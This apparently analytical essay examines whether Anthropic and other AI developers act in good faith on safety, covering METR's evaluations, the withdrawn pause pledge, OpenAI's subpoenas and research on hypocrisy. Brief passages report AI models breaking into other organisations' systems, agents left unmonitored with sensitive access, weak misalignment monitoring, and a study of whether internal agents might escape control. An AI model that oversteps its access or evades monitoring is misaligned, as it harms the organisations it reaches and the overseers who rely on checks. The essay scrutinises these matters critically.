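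This is probably the strongest item on Amodei's list, because the department had set a deadline and threatened penalties, so he knew roughly what would happen if he refused. Anthropic did benefit, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart and many AI researchers admired the refusal, which probably helped recruitment. But provoking the government for the sake of downloads would have been very risky. The refusal shows that Anthropic would give up a lot of money for a principle. It is weaker evidence about whether the company would slow down, since neither restriction limits how fast it builds better models.

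Google moved in the opposite direction. In 2018, after employee protests, it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Five months later it won a defence contract of the same size as Anthropic's. Google may sincerely believe that democracies need good weapons, but dropping the promise also opened a large market to it.

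Amodei's list also includes Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, which it said in 2025 would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. The refusal fits his long-held views about authoritarian governments, and it also keeps the models away from companies that might copy them. The largest item by value is a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund, which would be worth almost $50 billion at the valuation of nearly $1 trillion that Anthropic sought. That is a large gift, even if the reputation it earns might help a future share sale. But a company can give away stock and still develop AI just as fast, so the gift is better evidence of public spirit than of caution.

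### What outside evaluators could see

Anthropic has quickly improved the terms on which it gives evaluators access. When METR (2026) assessed the Mythos 5.1 model before its release in September, it worked unpaid, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary. On 15 October, the company announced that six METR staff would get desks, computers, and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

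A developer can still remove confidential details from an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry for anyone who wants the field to slow down, though a company protecting trade secrets would want the same redactions. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

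METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR reviewed the next risk report, which covered models up to mid-July, in two parts. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

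The most critical review came on 20 October. Anthropic had claimed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its makers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

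This is bad news about safety, because reassurance that depends on models being weak stops holding as they improve. It reflects better on Anthropic's motives, because the company had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. If Anthropic had wanted only praise, it could have hired a gentler reviewer, as its leaked draft bill would have allowed. But blocking the review would have caused a scandal, so Anthropic gave up less by letting it stand than the harsh verdict suggests.

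Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The critical reviews suggest that the ties haven't silenced METR, but they don't address Gyges's other complaint, that METR has too few staff and no power to make Anthropic act on its findings.

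Anthropic has also reported its own failures. In its August risk report, the company disclosed that one of its safety classifiers, which screen out dangerous requests, had a gap that it didn't notice for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal security blog. This somewhat undercuts Amodei's claim that strong biological safeguards were one of the company's sacrifices. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other admitted lapses, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The disclosures count in the company's favour, because outsiders would probably never have found out about the failures and each admission gives critics new material.

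Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models in the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents used inside the companies might escape their control. That makes it harder to treat access as evidence that Anthropic is unusually sincere, though the permanent access Anthropic granted in October went further.

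### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if necessary, even if other developers didn't. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI.

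Anthropic withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved protection against theft by foreign governments to the industry-wide recommendations. It wrote of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

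Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could no longer clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that Washington had become hostile to regulation, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. The RAND think tank, for example, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic also pointed to competition. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. A suspicious reader would say that Anthropic kept the promise while it was easy to keep and dropped it when it might have required a pause.

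The old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had always allowed exceptions. At first these applied only in an extreme emergency, but from October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because admitting it could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the withdrawal at first but came to think it better than keeping a promise Anthropic would probably have broken. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise prefers an open withdrawal to a silent breach. Both points are fair as a defence of Anthropic's honesty in 2026, but they also imply that for more than two years the company received credit for a commitment it was unlikely to keep.

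In exchange, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". It also said it would still delay in two cases. If it had a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have an equal, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that the danger was contained, or until it lost its lead. It would also wait if every competitor with such a model had strong safeguards and its own were worse. Anthropic judges whether these conditions apply and can change them. It revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

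State law does little to enforce the scaling policy. California requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, but Anthropic wrote a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. Presumably the state can fine the company for violating that document but not the scaling policy. Calvin complains that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally, where he and Amodei both expect some of the worst dangers. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

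### Promises at OpenAI, Google and xAI

By the time Anthropic changed its policy, its main competitors had already made theirs conditional. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic had broadened its own exception in October 2024, so all three companies loosened their promises within about six months.

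That complicates Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which responsible practices spread between companies. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. The eleven copied frameworks are good evidence for his theory. But companies can copy exceptions as easily as safeguards, and Williams and Freund worry that others will treat Anthropic's withdrawal as permission to do the same.

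OpenAI's clearest broken promise concerned computing power. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, over four years. Ten months later both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed people, that it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI had volunteered the figure and won praise and recruits with the announcement, then kept the chips for other work. In its defence, it could say that the four years had not passed and that other teams also did safety research.

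Developers have also fallen short of promises about testing. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its safety documentation only weeks later, although it had agreed at a summit in Seoul the year before to be open about such risks. Musk's xAI, which had made the same agreement, missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework by about three months. Haste and disorganisation would explain these cases as well as bad faith would, but in each one the product appeared on time while the safety work was rushed or late.

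OpenAI's change of corporate structure involved much more money. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2019 it created a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with the rest going to the non-profit. In December 2024 it proposed turning this into a conventional company that the non-profit would no longer control. Former employees and others objected, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to intervene, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control. The revised plan, completed that October, removed the limits on profit, gave the non-profit about 26% of the company, and left the non-profit's safety committee with the power to halt a release.

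OpenAI's founders had promised that any extraordinary profits would go to humanity, but investors now keep a large share of them. OpenAI had good reason to say that it couldn't raise enough money under the old rules, and a quarter of the company could fund a great deal of charity. This is also the best example here of outsiders limiting how far a developer backed away from a promise. They could do so because charity law gave two public officials power over the company, whereas nobody had similar power over the chips promised to the superalignment team.

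### Selling shares while warning

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale on 19 November 2026, enough to cover about a sixth of the computing deals on Calvin's list. Amodei calls those deals ordinary business that began before his September call for a slowdown. But a company that has sold shares on the prospect of rapid growth will find it harder to slow down later, because its shareholders can sell or complain.

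The sale has an innocent explanation: frontier AI is very expensive, and a company has to fund it. But the sale also gave the founders and many employees an easy way to become very rich from the race they warn about. It brings some openness, since public companies must publish accounts and can face lawsuits for misleading investors. Anthropic has some protection against shareholder pressure because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit. A trust with no financial stake in the company can also choose most of the board, though no outsider can make the trustees use that power.

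The table puts the main items in rough order, from the most costly to the most profitable.

| Conduct | Cost or gain to the company | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Defense Department's terms (2026) | Executives feared losing billions | Nobody |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks (2026) | Possibly billions, less if rivals also slowed | Nobody, though METR might notice a breach |
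| Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned customers (2025) | Hundreds of millions | Nobody |
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos (2026) | Lost sales, but large publicity | Nobody |
| Anthropic embeds METR's evaluators (2026) | Staff time and critical reviews | Nobody; Anthropic can end the access |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for research (2026) | Probably small | Nobody |
| OpenAI and Google publish late or hurry tests (2024–25) | Earlier releases | Nobody then; California can now fine missing reports |
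| OpenAI withholds promised computing power (2023–24) | More chips for products | Nobody |
| Google drops its weapons pledge (2025) | Access to defence contracts | Nobody |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (2026) | Freedom to keep training | Nobody could enforce the old promise |
| OpenAI removes its profit caps (2025) | Much easier fundraising | Two attorneys general |
| Anthropic sells shares (2026) | $81.3 billion | Investors can sue over false statements |

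Outsiders can enforce hardly any of the sacrifices. Anthropic could abandon its waiting period or send METR home tomorrow, and would lose only reputation.

### "If we stop, someone worse will lead"

Anthropic's main defence of its conduct is that a careful company can't make the world safe by being the only one to stop. It wrote in the new scaling policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

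One commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic quits, the chance is 60%. If it stays and has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the overall chance is about 67%, so staying looks better as long as Anthropic's presence doesn't speed anyone up. If the extra competition lowers the 80% and 60% figures by 10 points each, staying gives about 57%, which is worse than quitting. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so the argument depends on the size of that effect, which nobody has measured.

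Every developer can also make this calculation with the 80% assigned to itself. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google to build powerful AI. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to build it more carefully, and Musk later started xAI because he trusted neither company. Each new company presented itself as the safe alternative, though they can't all be the most careful, and each added another competitor to the race.

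Critics therefore object that a company could use the defence to justify dropping any safeguard that a rival lacked, and the rival could then do the same. This is a strong objection to the defence in its general form, but the defence clearly doesn't cover some conduct. A company doesn't lose the race by publishing a safety report on time or letting evaluators criticise it freely. A developer several months ahead of its less careful rivals can also wait six weeks without losing the lead. Anthropic's own delay shows this. In February it said it could not promise to hold back alone until its safeguards were good enough, but in November it did roughly that for a limited time.

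Calvin also objected to Anthropic's comment, after the September accord at the White House, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei contradicts the comment in a footnote to his November essay, where he writes that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. So Anthropic could fall somewhat behind and keep part of its influence.

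The defence also implies that, if rivals are the only obstacle to caution, Anthropic should want strong laws that bind them all. Williams and Freund made this point in March, when they thought the company's advocacy was weaker than its own reasoning required. Amodei has since asked for much stricter laws, which is consistent with the defence, but the draft bill that leaked in October was not. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. It would be easier to hold him to that if he said what evidence would convince him.

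## What do accusations of bad faith do to the policy debate?

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, a group of scientists, lawyers, campaigners and technology executives published an attack on the company's character. They didn't propose a law or name a bill. Accusations like this affect policy whether or not they are true, because legislators, voters and AI companies react to them.

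### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. The statement says the company uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

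The organiser was the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that also organised the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center announced that it had "joined a rare coalition", but six days later its newsletter said that it had led the effort (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*). About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November (Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 by 24 November.

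The signatories hold very different views about AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long doubted that AI threatens humanity. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's executive director, says the members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all fear any company that comes to believe its own supremacy is best for the world (Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

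Careful wording made such a broad coalition possible. The signatories assert that Anthropic *warns* of a loss of control, not that the warning is correct, so Pinker and Soares can both sign. The phrase "self-serving regulation" also covers opposite complaints. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, while an accelerationist like Verdon presumably thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation. The coalition's breadth is therefore good evidence that many kinds of people distrust Anthropic, but poor evidence for any particular charge. It wouldn't help a senator voting on the FRONTIER Act judge whether the bill is too strict or too weak. Several signatories have won the highest prizes in mathematics, but those prizes don't show expertise in lobbying.

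Anthropic had already answered most of the charges that autumn. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, the company told reporters that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). In October, Amodei welcomed the scrutiny in his reply to Nathan Calvin's list of complaints. According to Mowshowitz, he wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost daily.

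Investors didn't seem to mind the statement. The share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and was the largest in history. But the organisers may have cared more about the reaction of researchers Anthropic hopes to recruit, which is hard to judge from a share price.

Hendrycks also says that some groups agreed with the statement but were afraid to sign it. This is plausible, since a safety group may need Anthropic's cooperation, its employees' goodwill or its investors' donations. But readers cannot check the claim without names, and anyone who organises a petition has a motive to believe that its support is wider than it looks.

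### What the accusers stand to gain

Some signatories compete with Anthropic or would lose money under rules it supports. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and Joseph Jacks runs a fund that invests in open-source companies. Most of the others have no obvious financial interest.

The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Anthropic persuaded Senator Wiener to narrow. Hendrycks became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023, for a salary of $1 and no shares. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, and opponents of SB 1047 pointed out that such a company might gain customers if the bill passed. Hendrycks gave up his Gray Swan shares and challenged the investors fighting the bill to do the same. Giving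 up the shares was a costly sign of good faith, rare in this dispute, but it had no bearing on the bill's merits and didn't end the opposition.

Those who accuse Anthropic of wanting too much regulation have larger sums at stake. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the French developer Mistral, and its founders fund election campaigns against strict AI laws. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to measure how much of the September 2026 hostility to AI safety advocates came from such people. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left". All nine spiked after Coxon's resignation. The busiest accounts included people linked to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and the political group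 Leading the Future.

The study usefully shows who was posting, but it doesn't establish that anyone coordinated them. Coxon's announcement had 173 million views, so we'd expect a burst of hostile replies even if every critic acted alone. Johnston also looked for accounts that promoted these attacks, so we can't tell what share of all criticism came from the industry. Some of the most frequent posters had no known ties to the industry. One of the nine "lines of attack" is that existing liability law can substitute for new regulation, an ordinary policy position that deserves an answer, whoever holds it.

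Johnston isn't neutral either, since he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies, and signed the November statement. He concedes that many well-funded groups are also trying to spread their message about AI risk. He concludes that the accusation of a paid campaign fits the accusers as well as their targets. He is probably right, and that is a good reason to stop treating funding as the decisive question.

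Funding can also discourage accusations. The LessWrong post *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried* names three early investors in Anthropic. Facebook co-founder Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Tallinn are also among the largest donors to AI safety groups. Erick Erickson thinks such money makes safety groups promote the regulation Anthropic wants, but it could equally make them reluctant to criticise the company.

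Tallinn himself seems unsure what his money has achieved. When a commenter on the post asked whether the safety work he funded had made up for the companies' progress, he agreed that it was a real question and said his fund often debated such uncertainty. His funding also didn't keep everyone silent. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, two leaders of the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, signed the statement. But we see only the groups that spoke up, so we can infer little from their independence about those that didn't.

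### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to try to find out who was funding its critics. Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional company, and several non-profits also opposed the change. OpenAI suspected that Musk or another rival was backing them. NBC News found that at least seven groups had received subpoenas.

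Calvin's employer, Encode, which had about three full-time staff, was one of them. It had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing OpenAI's restructuring, and it was also promoting SB 53. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August, while the legislature was still considering the bill, with a demand for his private messages about it. He said that Musk did not fund Encode, and that Encode objected to handing over the messages but OpenAI never replied to the objection.

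Johnston also received a subpoena and said that Musk had given his group nothing. He said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the restructuring. He said insurers later refused to cover the group.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that several organisations, some of them new, had taken Musk's side against OpenAI, and that he thought it reasonable to ask who funded them and whether they were coordinating. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. But Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and that he might be risking his career by commenting.

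Kwon had a point about funding. Musk was a competitor as well as a plaintiff, and in 2015 he had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which OpenAI had also subpoenaed. A court might well want to know if he was secretly paying for friendly briefs. That would justify asking about money, but it is much harder to see why OpenAI needed a lobbyist's messages about a safety bill. Such a demand is frightening for a group with three employees, even if it never has to comply.

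Even if OpenAI had found that Musk was funding its critics, that wouldn't have answered their main argument, which was that a charity shouldn't give up control of a company it had promised to run for humanity's benefit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware took that concern seriously enough to negotiate over it. OpenAI was making the same mistake as people who dismiss Amodei's warnings because he owns shares in Anthropic.

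### When accusations work

Accusations can make a company behave better. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take away departing employees' shares unless they promised never to criticise it. Altman said he was embarrassed, and within about a week OpenAI was releasing former employees from the promise. Vox had documents showing a specific fault that OpenAI could fix quickly.

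Critics of Anthropic's draft bill had similar success in October 2026. Charlie Bullock, Calvin and others objected to particular clauses, and within days the company promised to revise the preemption language. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also walked back a claim it had made in a letter to Congress, that its models' break-ins at other organisations were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals.

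Amodei's reply to Calvin shows the limits of this pressure. He agreed that the letter, the draft bill and the remark about doing safety "from second place" could have been handled better. He defended everything expensive on the list, including the computing deals and the heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, as ordinary business. Critics got him to admit easily corrected mistakes in what Anthropic wrote and said, but not mistakes in what it was building. The company did delay its next model in November, after two months of intense criticism, but Amodei has given other reasons for the delay, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the critics contributed.

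Pressure can also make a company more secretive. If other developers conclude from Anthropic's leak that written proposals are dangerous, they will make their requests by phone, and critics will have fewer written details to object to.

### From the bill to its backers

It is easier to argue about people's motives than about the clauses of a bill. In October 2025 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic as one of the good companies. Sacks called him the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against President Trump and added, "All we needed to know." Musk agreed. Sacks then accused Anthropic of using Democratic states to bring in "Woke AI" rules, according to 404 Media. He apparently meant SB 53. Readers of the exchange would have learned a lot about Hoffman's politics without finding out what was wrong with making large developers publish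 their safety protocols.

Accusations of bad faith can sink a sound proposal, or at least make it harder to discuss. Opponents blamed SB 1047 on leading AI companies, though those companies didn't want the bill as Wiener wrote it. Similarly, attacks on METR became one of Johnston's nine categories, and he thinks the likely cause was Amodei's essay, which had named METR as an example of an outside evaluator. Some complaints about METR's independence are fair, but it was doing much the same work before Amodei praised it, when few people outside the field had any opinion of it.

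Some questions about a sponsor belong in a debate about a bill. If the bill would let Anthropic choose and pay its own evaluator, the company's interests matter because it could abuse that choice. Legislators can fix that by having a public body assign evaluators. Speculating about whether Amodei is a good man doesn't help them amend the bill.

### The price of speaking

The November statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing to build superintelligence too, but singles out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". This is a fair reason up to a point. People take jobs at Anthropic because of its reputation, as Coxon did, and a false reputation can mislead them in a way that a rival's silence can't. But it implies the strange rule that a developer is safe from the charge of hypocrisy if it takes the same risks and never mentions them.

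Anthropic's candour about open-weight models also hurt it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the July 2026 letter, in which Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others urged Washington not to restrict such models. Google and OpenAI signed at little risk to themselves, although both also depend on closed models. That left Anthropic to defend their shared business model alone, and gave critics a single company to accuse of wanting to suppress open models.

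The government can do more damage to an AI company than critics can. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It listed investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company said it expected to continue its political advocacy anyway.

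This danger had already partly materialised when the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk, though the department was punishing it for refusing certain military uses, not for talking about extinction. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) describes the label as an attempt to destroy the company over modest ethical guidelines. Other developers will have noticed that an angry official can use a company's stated principles against it.

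### How lawmakers respond to the warnings

Lawmakers have been both suspicious of AI companies' calls for regulation and receptive to them, sometimes in the same hearing. When Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, Dick Durbin, a Democrat, said he couldn't recall companies ever coming to plead for regulation. John Kennedy, a Republican, asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such an agency, and Altman said he loved his current job. The exchange was friendly, but Kennedy was inviting the industry to choose its own regulator, which is what people who worry about regulatory capture fear most.

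That September two other senators at the hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework that included licences for advanced models. Congress did not enact it. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that used its AI, Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation, and a House committee asked Amodei to testify. LeCun warned that Murphy was "being played", but nobody seems to have publicly changed their mind as a result.

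The reaction was larger in September 2026. In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say that attention surged after Coxon's resignation and grew further when chief executives called for a slowdown. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than in the previous year, and says many lawmakers began calling for regulation. Amodei's essay appeared within days of Coxon's post, so we can't separate the effect of a company's warning from the effect of a warning by a man who had quit over the danger.

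Politicians mostly took the warnings as support for what they already wanted. Sanders, a long-standing critic of large companies, cited them when he promised to ban superintelligence. President Trump, who opposed new regulation, called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". The White House shared a post in which the Pentagon called for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Amodei thinks the public's "crisis of trust" began long before AI. In his August post, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, he says ordinary people have for decades suspected companies and governments of trying to cheat them. If so, people will believe an accusation of bad faith on little evidence, and a company can't refute it by saying it means well.

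### What experiments on motive and hypocrisy suggest

Most of the relevant experiments are about subjects other than AI. In 1986 the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described a plan for nuclear disarmament to American pedestrians. When they attributed it to President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The 46-point difference between Reagan and Gorbachev suggests that many people judged the sponsor more than the plan, though they may reasonably have wondered what an adversary knew that they didn't.

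Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber studied hypocrisy more directly in experiments published in 2019. They told participants about a climate expert who recommended policies to cut emissions. Participants supported the policies less if the expert used a lot of energy at home, even though this has no bearing on whether a carbon tax works. The drop in support was much smaller if the expert had since reformed. If people react to AI companies in the same way, charges of hypocrisy against Anthropic will reduce support for its proposals as well as harm its reputation, and it could win back some of that support by changing its conduct.

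In a 2009 study, Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz gave people conflicting information about a company's social responsibility. People saw the company as more hypocritical when its high-minded statement came before the bad behaviour than when the statement came afterwards. A developer that publishes a strict safety policy and later falls short may therefore face more anger than one that publishes a policy only after something goes wrong.

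In a 2014 study by George Newman and Daylian Cain, participants judged a man who volunteered at a homeless shelter to impress a woman more harshly than one who took a job in a coffee shop for the same reason, although only the first had helped anybody. The gap closed when the researchers reminded participants that the volunteer could have done no good at all. Similarly, the public may resent a company that profits from a useful safety rule more than one that profits without such a rule. Comparing Anthropic with its competitors, and not only with an ideal developer, would correct for this, but it would also make almost any conduct look good if the competitors were bad enough.

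These were mostly short encounters with invented people or companies. The effects on legislators could be smaller, because they have staff, hearings and months to read a bill, or larger if their voters are angry.

A 2017 study by Jillian Jordan and three colleagues helps explain the wording of the November statement. They found that people dislike hypocrites mainly for giving a false impression of their own virtue, and are much more forgiving of someone who condemns a practice but admits to doing it too. Anthropic has always admitted that it builds the technology it warns about, so on this account the contradiction alone shouldn't anger people very much. An accusation of concealment would, and the signatories made one by writing that Anthropic had "quietly" weakened its pledges. That word is wrong for the most important pledge, the promise to pause, because Anthropic announced the withdrawal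 in February and published its reasons.
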